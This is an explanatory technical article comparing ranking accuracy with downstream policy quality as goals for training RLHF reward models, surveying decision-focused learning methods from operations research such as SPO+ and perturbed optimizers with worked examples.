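# Should reward models be trained for the quality of the policy they produce or for ranking accuracy?

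## How reward models are trained, scored and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers a language model writes. It learns from people's judgements and then stands in for those people, who could never read every answer that training generates. Developers use the scores to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

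Developers usually train and evaluate a reward model on pairs of answers, where the goal is to give the higher score to the answer people preferred. They then use it to train the language model that users interact with. A reward model that ranks pairs well can still produce a mediocre language model. Researchers are studying how closely ranking accuracy is related to the quality of the resulting language model, as well as a proposal to train reward models directly for that quality.

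*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that a learning agent could infer its objective from comparisons between behaviours to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. In conventional reinforcement learning, a designer writes the objective as a numerical reward. This is difficult for tasks where success is hard to measure, and agents often exploit loopholes in that reward. In some earlier work, people rewarded agents directly or advised them on which action to take. Researchers tried the comparison method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text.

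### From comparisons to scores

The classic recipe has three steps, which Lambert describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Its best-known early use was InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used 31,000 further prompts to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step needed no human labels.

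A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer removed, so that it puts out a single number where it would otherwise predict the next word. To turn pairs into a training loss, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

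$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs, with y_w for the answer the labeler preferred and y_l for the other:

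$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\right)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points below.

This formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The size of the gap reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other. If 88 of 100 people prefer one, the loss is lowest when its score is two points higher. The formula has no term for how likely the language model is to write either answer, or for how good the answers are, so a pair of bad answers counts as much in training as a pair of excellent ones.

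### From scores to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers use a reward model with the policy in two main ways.

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, class this as an inference-time method because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged and requires extra computation for every prompt. Developers also select answers this way to fine-tune the policy on them.

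The other way is to change the policy itself. Here the usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting point, which is normally the model that imitated the human demonstrations:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the new policy π with the starting policy π_ref. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. A larger beta, the weight on the KL penalty, keeps the new policy closer to the starting one. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to guard against over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people want falls. Some recipes for training step-by-step reasoning leave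 the penalty out.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When beta is 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by about 2.7.

Nobody can compute this distribution for a real language model because there are too many possible answers to list. Developers instead move the policy toward it with policy gradient methods, which sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust the parameters a little at a time. Answers that score above the policy's current average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. The size of an answer's effect is roughly its probability times the distance of its score from the average, so answers the policy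 rarely writes have little effect on training. The common methods differ mainly in how they estimate the average. PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate it and limits the size of each update. RLOO compares each answer's score with the mean score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. GRPO also compares scores within such a group, and divides the differences by the spread of the scores.

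### Accuracy, policy quality and regret

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define ranking accuracy on a test set where each item has a prompt, one answer labelled best, and K worse answers. The reward model gets an item right only if it scores the best answer above all the others, and its ranking accuracy is the share of items it gets right. With K = 1, the items are ordinary pairs, and random scores would get half of them right. Malik and colleagues use K = 3 for most of their benchmark, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

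Policy quality refers to a different object. Let r* be the true reward, the quality people actually want. The quality of a policy is the average true reward of the answers it gives:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r^*(x,y)\right]$$

Regret is the quality lost by optimizing a reward model r when one would have liked to optimize the truth. If π_r is the policy that a given procedure produces from r, then

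$$\text{Regret}(r) = J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_r)$$

For best-of-N, the average regret cannot fall below zero, because choosing by the true reward always picks the best of the N samples. Under a KL penalty, the average regret can be negative, because a reward model whose score differences are all larger than the true ones moves the policy further from the reference policy than the true reward would, and this sometimes improves the policy. A fair comparison of two reward models therefore requires their scores to be on the same scale.

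Ouyang and colleagues measured both the ranking accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models and the quality of its policy. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had contributed to the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so perfect accuracy was not possible. To judge the policy, the team had people compare its answers with GPT-3's. For the largest models, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

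The quality of the policy a reward model produces matters more than its ranking accuracy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call measuring it the ultimate test of a reward model, but a prohibitively expensive one, because a new language model must be trained and evaluated for every candidate. Measuring ranking accuracy takes one pass over a file of labelled answers. It also doesn't require the true reward, which nobody can observe, only preference labels, which annotators can supply. Shang and colleagues give this as a main reason for its adoption.

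The habit of scoring reward models by ranking accuracy also follows from RLHF's separation of reward learning from policy training. Kaufmann and colleagues say one benefit of this separation is that developers can use standard supervised learning for the reward model and evaluate it in isolation. The natural held-out test for a model fitted to pairs is more pairs. Neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy involves the policy, and the two largely agree because the Bradley–Terry loss is close to a smooth count of misranked pairs.

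### Four answers and two reward models

A reward model can rank more pairs correctly than another and still put a worse answer first. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with true values of 10, 4, 3 and 2. Reward model A swaps the top two and ranks everything else correctly, so it gets five of the six pairs right. Reward model B puts the best answer first but reverses the other three, so it gets three of the six right, no better than chance.

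In best-of-4, if the policy produces each answer once, the user receives the answer worth 4 under A, a regret of 6. Under B, the user receives the answer worth 10, a regret of 0, because B's ranking mistakes are all among the answers the user doesn't see.

Best-of-N returns only the answer with the top score, whereas a policy trained under a KL penalty spreads its probability across answers. Suppose each reward model scores the four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 in its own order, and the starting policy writes each answer equally often, for an average value of 4.75. At a beta of 1, the exact solution gives the answers ranked first to fourth probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Reward model A ranks the answer worth 4 first, so that answer gets the 64%.

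| | Reward model A | Reward model B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, in order of score | 4, 10, 3, 2 | 10, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 4, 3, 2 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Value of the best-of-4 answer | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Average value, beta = 10 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Average value, beta = 1 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Average value, beta = 0.5 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

With a beta of 10, the policy barely changes, and the choice of reward model makes little difference. As beta shrinks, the policy trained with B improves steadily. The policy trained with A improves a little, then gets worse, and at a beta of 0.5 it is slightly worse than before training, even though its average score under A rises throughout.

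One problem with accuracy is that it counts errors but ignores their size. In the mildest possible selection, the policy offers two different answers at random and the reward model chooses between them. Each of the six pairs is then equally likely, as in the accuracy figure. A's one error loses 6 points, while B's three errors lose 1, 2 and 1. Averaged over the six pairs, A loses 1 point and B loses about 0.67, so B does better even with this mild selection.

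B is not the better reward model in general. If the second answer were worth 9.9 instead of 4, both accuracies would stay the same, but A's swap would do almost no harm. At a beta of 1, A's policy would average 9.1 and B's only 7.5. The starting policy matters too. Suppose the values are unchanged, but the starting policy writes the answer worth 4 just 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time. A still scores that answer too high, but optimization has only a small probability to multiply, so both policies average about 7.4. The harm from an error depends on how likely the policy is to give the affected answers, how much the confused answers differ in value, and how strongly the policy is optimized for the scores.

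A different accuracy measure, which treats the four answers as one item with K = 3, would have caught A's mistake. A fails that item and B passes, which matches the best-of-4 result. But A would also fail if the second answer's true value were 9.9, when the mistake would lower the result by only 0.1 points. The spacing of the scores also affects the policy, even when their order is perfect. A policy trained at a beta of 1 would average 7.7 with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but 9.98 with the true values as scores.

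An invented example can prove that higher ranking accuracy doesn't always produce a better policy, but it can't show how often this happens with real reward models, whose test sets contain thousands of items and whose errors may be more evenly spread. Two questions therefore remain. The first is whether, in practice, the reward model with the higher ranking accuracy trains the better policy. The second is whether developers would get better policies by replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with one that weights each error by how much it harms the policy. Operations research already has a family of such losses, used in decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to.

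## How operations research trains predictors for decisions

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics for finding the best decision under constraints, such as the fastest delivery route or the cheapest schedule for a set of power plants. People often have to decide before they know all the numbers. A delivery company knows the roads but not this afternoon's travel times, so it trains a model to predict them from features such as the weather and the time of day. It then passes the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the best route for any list of travel times. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call this predict-then-optimize. RLHF has a similar structure, with a reward model as the predictor and policy training as the optimization.

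In two-stage training, developers first fit the predictor for accuracy, usually by minimizing squared error, and then run the solver on its predictions. The training loss doesn't depend on how the predictions will be used. Decision-focused learning includes the solver in training, so that the loss reflects the routes the predictions lead to.

### Two routes to the same address

Suppose a driver can take route 1, which takes 10 minutes, or route 2, which takes 11. One model predicts 10.6 and 10.4 minutes. It is off by 0.6 minutes on each route, for a mean squared error of 0.36, but the solver picks route 2 and the driver loses a minute. Another model predicts 5 and 20 minutes. Its mean squared error is 53, yet the solver correctly picks route 1.

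Perfect predictions would always lead to the right route, so accuracy and good decisions conflict only because real models make errors. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) points out that training implicitly trades errors in some places for errors in others. Two-stage training makes this trade-off without accounting for how the errors affect the decision.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the point with 20 examples, each with one feature and the costs of two roads. The true costs follow curves, but the model can only draw a straight line for each road, so it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. The solver picks whichever road has the lower line, so the decision depends only on where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the wrong road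 for a range of feature values. The lines fitted for the decision fit the data badly, but they cross in the right place, and the solver picks the right road in all 20 examples.

### The SPO loss

Write c for the list of true costs, one per road, and ĉ for the predicted list. A decision w has a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so the product c⊤w is the route's total cost. Let S be the set of possible decisions and w*(ĉ) the one the solver picks when it works from ĉ. The SPO loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, named after their paper's title, is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest possible true cost:

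$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

This is regret, with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. The prediction (10.6, 10.4) has an SPO loss of 1 minute, and (5, 20) has a loss of 0. Multiplying all the predictions by ten doesn't change the loss, because the solver still picks the same route. Travel times also vary between days with identical features, but a route's cost is the sum of its roads' costs, so the best choice depends only on each road's average cost given the features, and the predictor needs to output only one number per road.

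The definition needs a rule for ties. A model that predicted zero for every road would make all routes look equally good, and the solver might by chance return the best one every time, giving a useless model a perfect score. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by scoring the model on the worst of the tied routes.

Gradient descent can't minimize the SPO loss. It adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and it finds that direction by measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. By the chain rule, that response is a product of three factors: how the loss changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the predictions, and how the predictions change with the parameters. The middle factor is almost always zero. If the predicted time for route 2 rises from 10.4 to 10.5 minutes, the solver still picks route 2 and the loss is still 1. The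 loss drops to 0 only when the prediction passes 10.6. The gradient doesn't exist at that jump and is zero everywhere else, so training never changes the parameters.

Minimizing the SPO loss by other methods is also difficult. The number of errors a yes-or-no classifier makes is a special case of this loss, and minimizing that number is NP-hard in many cases, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

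### A convex surrogate: SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a surrogate loss, one that training can minimize in place of the SPO loss. They call it SPO+:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w \;+\; 2\,\hat c^\top w^*(c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c)$$

For the prediction (10.6, 10.4), the entries of c − 2ĉ are −11.2 and −9.8, so the maximum is −9.8. The second term, twice the predicted time of the truly best route, is 21.2, and the last term is 10. The loss is −9.8 + 21.2 − 10 = 1.4. For (5, 20), the entries are 0 and −29, so the loss is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0.

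The formula comes from raising the SPO loss in steps until it is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that gradient descent can't get trapped in a poor local minimum. The SPO loss is computed only over routes that are optimal under the predictions. The first step allows any route, but subtracts α times the amount by which the route's predicted cost exceeds the lowest predicted cost. With the best choice of α, this doesn't change the loss. The second step fixes α at 2 for every training example, which is reasonable because scaling the predictions can compensate. The third step replaces the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the truly best route, which can't be lower. In the example, the loss is still 1 after the second step. The third step replaces 10.4 with 10.6, and this difference is multiplied by α, which adds 0.4 to the loss.

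SPO+ is thus never smaller than the SPO loss, and it has a usable slope. Where it has a kink, developers use a subgradient, which plays the role of the gradient at such points:

$$2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right)$$

The list 2ĉ − c is what the prediction would be if its errors were twice as large. Training solves the problem with this list and compares the chosen route with the best one. For the prediction (10.6, 10.4), doubling the errors gives (11.2, 9.8), and the solver picks route 2. The subgradient is (2, −2), so gradient descent lowers the prediction for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. For (5, 20), doubling the errors gives (0, 29). The solver still picks route 1, so the subgradient is zero.

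With two routes, of which route 1 is faster by a minute, SPO+ simplifies to

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - 2(\hat c_2 - \hat c_1)\right)$$

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this depends only on the gap between two predictions. It reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one. If gradient descent acted directly on the predictions with a step size of 0.1, it would take two steps to get there from (10.6, 10.4):

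| Predicted minutes | Mean squared error | Route chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 0.36 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 (after one step) | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10.2 and 10.8 (after two steps) | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 20 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first step the decision is already right, but only by a small margin, so training with SPO+ continues to widen the margin. The hinge loss, long used to train classifiers in machine learning, has the same shape, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ reduces to it in the yes-or-no case.

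SPO+ never corrects the prediction (5, 20). A company that wants to show drivers believable arrival times as well as good routes would need to add an accuracy term. Elmachtoub and Grigas note that developers can combine the two kinds of loss.

A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it also minimizes the original loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ when the full distribution of costs is known, continuous, and symmetric about its mean, as a bell curve is. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) ext
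ends the result to finite training sets by bounding how much SPO loss can remain when a model's SPO+ loss is close to the lowest possible.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Some decisions respond smoothly to predictions, so developers can use the chain rule after all. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) studied such decisions, including how much electricity to generate when demand is uncertain. Generating too much or too little costs money, and a slightly higher demand forecast leads to slightly higher output.

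Donti and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that the best decision satisfies, to compute how the decision changes with the forecast. These conditions extend the rule that a function's slope is zero at its minimum to problems with constraints. Differentiating both sides of the equations gives a system of linear equations for the missing middle factor of the chain rule, the derivative of the decision with respect to the forecast. This method, called implicit differentiation, requires only the solver's final answer, not the steps that led to it. It works reliably when the objective and the constraints are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward everywhere.

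Route choice isn't like this, because the best route jumps from one option to another. Wilder and colleagues smooth the problem in two ways. They let the decision take fractional values, as if traffic could split between routes, and they add a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared shares. If w is the share of traffic on route 1, the solver now minimizes

$$\hat c_1 w + \hat c_2 (1-w) + \gamma\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right)$$

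At the minimum the slope is zero, so ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ + γ(4w − 2) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to ĉ₁ gives

$$1 + 4\gamma\,\frac{dw}{d\hat c_1} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw}{d\hat c_1} = -\frac{1}{4\gamma}$$

Without the penalty, γ is zero and the first equation becomes 1 = 0, which reflects the original problem's missing derivative. With γ = 1, the prediction (10.6, 10.4) sends 45% of the traffic down route 1, and the average trip actually takes 10.55 minutes. Each minute added to ĉ₁ would raise that average by 0.25 minutes, and each minute added to ĉ₂ would lower it by 0.25. Gradient descent therefore lowers ĉ₁ and raises ĉ₂, which is the right direction for both.

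With a small penalty (γ = 0.05), a predicted gap of 0.2 minutes is enough to send all the traffic down route 2, and the gradient is zero again. A large γ gives a gradient over a wider range of predictions, but it trains the model for a problem less like the real one. Wilder and colleagues prove that the penalty can raise the solution's predicted cost by at most γ times the squared diameter of the set of possible decisions. For the two routes, the squared diameter is 2. After training, they set γ to zero, and the solver returns ordinary, unsplit routes.

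They also adapted the method to choosing a limited number of items when each new item adds less value than the one before, such as picking a few films to recommend. Here the fractional decision gives each item a probability of inclusion, and a rounding algorithm uses those probabilities to select a set.

### Adding noise to the predictions

Random noise can also smooth out the jumps. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random numbers to the predictions, run the solver, and average the decisions over many draws. Each draw still produces a single route, but the average changes gradually as the predictions change.

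When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and the decision is a choice from a list, the average has an exact formula. The chance of choosing each option is proportional to e^(−ĉ/ε), where ε is the size of the noise. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form. With ε = 1, the prediction (10.6, 10.4) gives route 1 a 45% chance, so the driver loses 0.55 minutes on average. The slope of that loss is about 0.25 with respect to ĉ₁ and −0.25 with respect to ĉ₂, almost the same as with the quadratic penalty at γ = 1.

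Routes through a real road network have no such formula, so Berthet and colleagues estimate the average and its derivative by sampling. If the noise is Gaussian, they can estimate the derivative by multiplying each sampled decision by the noise that produced it, averaging the products, and dividing by ε. The method works with any existing solver, and the draws can run in parallel. Less noise brings the smoothed problem closer to the real one but, as with γ, makes the gradient less informative.

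Berthet and colleagues also offer a convex loss for training data that contain good decisions but no costs. Its gradient is the difference between the average noisy decision and the decision in the data. With two options and Gumbel noise of size 1, this loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss for predicting which option is better. It treats a route that is a second slower the same as one that is an hour slower.

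### Treating the solver as a black box

Both kinds of smoothing so far work only on certain optimization problems. The noise method of Berthet and colleagues, for instance, requires that the objective be linear in the predicted quantities and that the predictions not affect the constraints. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, 2023) removes these restrictions by using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that is the ancestor of the policy gradient methods used in RLHF.

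During training, their model predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each unknown quantity. Training draws a sample ĉ from this distribution, runs the solver on it and records the regret. The gradient estimate is

$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c)\;\nabla \log p(\hat c)$$

where p(ĉ) is the probability density of the sample. For the mean, the second factor is simply (ĉ − μ)/σ². Suppose μ is (10.6, 10.4), σ is 1, and the sample is (11.0, 10.2). The solver picks route 2 at a regret of 1, and the gradient estimate is (0.4, −0.2). Gradient descent moves the mean away from this sample, which lowers the prediction for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. A sample that leads to the right route has zero regret and changes nothing. Over many samples the estimates average about (0.28, −0.28).

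This method uses only the solver's decision and the cost of that decision. It therefore works for nonlinear objectives, whole-number decisions and unknown quantities in the constraints. A factory might plan its production from a demand forecast that turns out too low and then have to buy the missing goods from a more expensive supplier. Silvestri and colleagues include the cost of such corrections in the regret.

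The disadvantage is a noisy gradient, because training adjusts every prediction using a single number. To reduce the noise, Silvestri and colleagues standardize the regrets within each batch of examples, much as GRPO does with rewards. They found that one sample per example was usually enough. They also let training adjust σ, which tended to shrink over time. After training, the solver receives only the mean.

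### Losses from finite differences

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, start from the lowest cost that the solver can find, V(ĉ). Unlike the decision, this number changes continuously with the predictions. If the predictions move a small distance h in the direction of the true costs c, V rises by h times the true cost of the chosen decision. The quantity developers want to minimize is therefore the slope of V in a known direction, and two calls to the solver give an estimate of it:

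$$\frac{V(\hat c + hc) - V(\hat c - hc)}{2h}$$

If the prediction is (10.6, 10.4) and h = 0.5, adding half the true costs gives (15.6, 15.9), with a lowest cost of 15.6 on route 1. Subtracting half the true costs gives (5.6, 4.9), with a lowest cost of 4.9 on route 2. The difference between the two lowest costs is 10.7, which, divided by 2h = 1, estimates the decision's true cost of 11. The gradient of this estimate is the difference between the two decisions divided by 2h, or (1, −1), which again points the right way. With h = 0.1, the solver picks route 2 both times and the gradient is zero.

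Gupta and Huang focus mostly on a one-sided version, (V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc))/h, which is never lower than the true cost of the decision. For two routes, its slope is nonzero only where the decision is right by a margin smaller than h. The prediction (10.6, 10.4) lies outside that range for every h, so this example would give no gradient, and training has to rely on other examples that fall within the range.

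These losses aren't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. But Gupta and Huang prove that, as the data grow, the regret of the model that minimizes the one-sided loss approaches the lowest its model class can achieve, even if the class doesn't contain the true model. Elmachtoub and Grigas's guarantee for SPO+ assumes that it does. Gupta and Huang's proof assumes that the predictions vary smoothly enough across examples. They also argue that losing convexity matters little in practice, because training a neural network is a non-convex problem even with a convex loss.

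### When only the chosen decision's outcome is known

The two-route example assumes that someone knows how long both routes took, but a delivery company usually has records only of the trips its drivers made. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of feedback. With full feedback, the record shows the travel time on every road. With semi-bandit feedback, it shows the time on each road the driver used. With bandit feedback, it shows only the total time of the trip.

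*Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to fill in the missing costs before training with SPO+ or a similar loss. Suppose that, under similar conditions, drivers took route 1 on 80% of past trips and route 2 on 20%, and that one trip on route 2 took 11 minutes.

The direct method fits a cost model to the recorded trips and uses its predictions for both routes, say 10.6 minutes for route 1 and 10.4 for route 2. Any error in the model carries over into the decision loss. A weighting method divides the observed time of 11 minutes by the 0.2 chance that a driver would take route 2, so the trip counts as 55 minutes for route 2 and 0 for route 1. The average over all trips is right, but individual values vary widely. The doubly robust method starts from the cost model and adds a weighted correction for the route taken. The model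 was 0.6 minutes too low on route 2, so the estimate becomes 10.4 + 0.6/0.2 = 13.4, while route 1 stays at 10.6. The average is right if either the cost model or the probabilities are right.

None of these methods can estimate the travel time of a route if past trips provide no information about it. In a larger network, trips that share roads help provide the missing information, because each trip's total time is the sum of its road times. Hu and colleagues also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of route and the travel time. If drivers avoided route 1 whenever the radio reported an accident, and the records omit those reports, route 1 will look faster than it is.

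Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, consider choices between two actions for which no formula connects costs to outcomes. A website shows a visitor one of two advertisements, for example, and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that one. Fine-tuning a language model is another of their examples, with the prompt as the situation and the completion as the action. They match each record i with the most similar record j in which the other action was taken, and use the loss

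$$\frac{|y_i - y_j|}{1 + \exp\left(k\;\text{sgn}(y_i - y_j)\,(\hat f_i - \hat f_j)\right)}$$

Here y is the observed reward, f̂ is the model's prediction of it, and sgn is +1 or −1 depending on which reward was higher. When the two predictions differ by a wide margin, the fraction is close to zero if the model ranks the pair correctly and close to the reward difference if it doesn't. The constant k sets how sharp the transition is. If route 1 took 10 minutes one morning and route 2 took 11 on a similar morning, the prediction (10.6, 10.4) has a loss of 0.55 with k = 1 and 0.88 with k = 10. The prediction (5, 20) has a loss of almost zero in both cases.

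Tan and Frazier explain why squared error can fail here even with plenty of data. If rain adds 20 minutes to both routes, the best choice stays the same, but a model trained on squared error can reduce its error a lot by predicting the effect of rain. A model with limited capacity may learn that effect and predict the small difference between the routes poorly. In their loss, anything that shifts both predictions equally cancels out. They prove that regret approaches the lowest the model class allows when the data include both outcomes for each situation. With matched records, the method depends on how similar the matches are.

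The methods of Hu and colleagues and of Tan and Frazier learn from a fixed set of old records. Benslimane and colleagues instead train on-policy, meaning that the data come from the decisions of the policy in training. In each round, the model sees the current conditions and samples a list of predicted costs, the solver picks a route, and the driver reports how long it took. Training then combines two gradients:

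- The score-function gradient multiplies the reported cost by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled prediction, as in Silvestri and colleagues' method. It is right on average but noisy.
- The plug-in gradient comes from a second model, which estimates the cost of every road from all the trips so far. Training treats these estimates as the true costs in SPO+ or another surrogate. This gradient is less noisy, but it is biased for as long as the estimates are poor.

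In Benslimane and colleagues' experiments, the weight on the score-function gradient falls as the second model improves. The second model's target is stable because the average time on a road doesn't depend on which policy chose the route. The policy must still try enough different routes for the second model to learn the costs that matter. They prove that, with a fixed weight, the average squared gradient of the policy's expected cost shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though that point may not be the best policy overall.

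### Data and solver requirements

| Method | What the data must contain | What training needs from the solver |
|---|---|---|
| SPO+ (Elmachtoub and Grigas) | Every cost | Calls only; linear objective |
| Implicit differentiation (Donti and colleagues; Wilder and colleagues) | Every cost or other unknown quantity | A smooth problem, or a smoothed version of it, with optimality conditions to differentiate |
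| Perturbed solver (Berthet and colleagues) | Every cost, or good decisions to imitate | Calls only, usually several per example; linear objective |
| Finite differences (Gupta and Huang) | Every cost | Two calls per example; linear objective |
| Score function (Silvestri and colleagues) | Enough to work out the regret of any sampled decision | Calls only; almost any problem |
| Estimated costs (Hu and colleagues) | The total cost of each past decision, with enough variety among decisions | Whatever the chosen surrogate needs |
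| Matched records (Tan and Frazier) | The reward of each past action, with similar cases for the other action | Nothing; the choice is between two actions |
| On-policy mixture (Benslimane and colleagues) | The cost of each new decision | Calls only; linear objective |

Even methods that need only calls to the solver can take a lot of computation, because they call it throughout training. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) reduces the number of calls for problems that involve picking one option from each of several groups under shared limits. For example, a company might assign each delivery to one van without exceeding any van's capacity. Solving the problem also gives a dual variable for each shared limit, which measures how much a little more capacity would be worth. Between calls, training subtracts these dual variables from the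 predicted values, turns the results into probabilities within each group, and raises the average true value of the options under those probabilities. It calls the solver only occasionally to update the dual variables.

If the groups share no limits, there are no prices to compute, so training doesn't need the solver. Choosing the best of N listed answers to a prompt is a problem of this kind. But when the optimization is a full run of policy training, each call to the solver means training a language model.

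## When decision-trained predictors beat accurate ones

Decision-focused training takes more computation than two-stage training, so it is worth using only if it improves decisions. In experiments, it usually improves them when the predictor can't fit the data well. When the predictor can fit the data well, two-stage training often does as well or better, and theory helps explain why.

### Experiments with routes and portfolios

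Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their SPO+ loss on a synthetic problem in which they controlled how badly the predictor fit. A driver crosses a 5-by-5 grid of junctions from one corner to the opposite one. The grid has 40 roads, and a linear model predicts the cost of each from five features. The true cost of a road is

$$c = \left[(z + 3)^{\text{deg}} + 1\right]\varepsilon$$

where z is a scaled sum of some of the features and ε is random noise of up to 50% either way. The value of z is typically within about 0.7 of zero. At degree 1, the cost before noise then ranges from 3.3 to 4.7 and is a linear function of the features. At degree 8 it ranges from about 800 to 35,000 along a steep curve, which no linear model can follow.

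Elmachtoub and Grigas trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples and repeated each setting 50 times. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ produced about equally good routes, though least squares did slightly better when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ did better. They also tried random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves. At degrees 6 and 8 with 1,000 examples, random forests did better than least squares but clearly worse than SPO+, even though SPO+ trained only a linear model. With 5,000 examples, random forests did about as well as SPO+.

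Part of this gap comes from outliers rather than from training for decisions. At high degrees a few roads are extremely expensive, and squared error gives them a lot of weight. Linear models trained on absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers, did about as well as random forests at degrees 6 and 8 with 1,000 examples. SPO+ still beat them, so outliers don't explain the whole gap.

In a second experiment, an investor divides money among 50 assets to get the highest return within a risk limit. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ needed higher degrees to pull ahead. This may be because, even at degree 16, a typical change in the features moves an asset's expected return only between about 5% and 19%, and a straight line fits that curve fairly well.

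Mandi and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten decision-focused methods with two-stage training on several problems. For the route problem they used 1,000 training examples and ten random starting points per method:

| Degree | Lowest regret | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-stage | SPO+ slightly behind, the other nine methods far behind |
| 2 | Two-stage and SPO+ | Tied for best |
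| 4 | I-MLE, a method that adds noise to the predictions | Also behind SPO+ and the perturbed solver |
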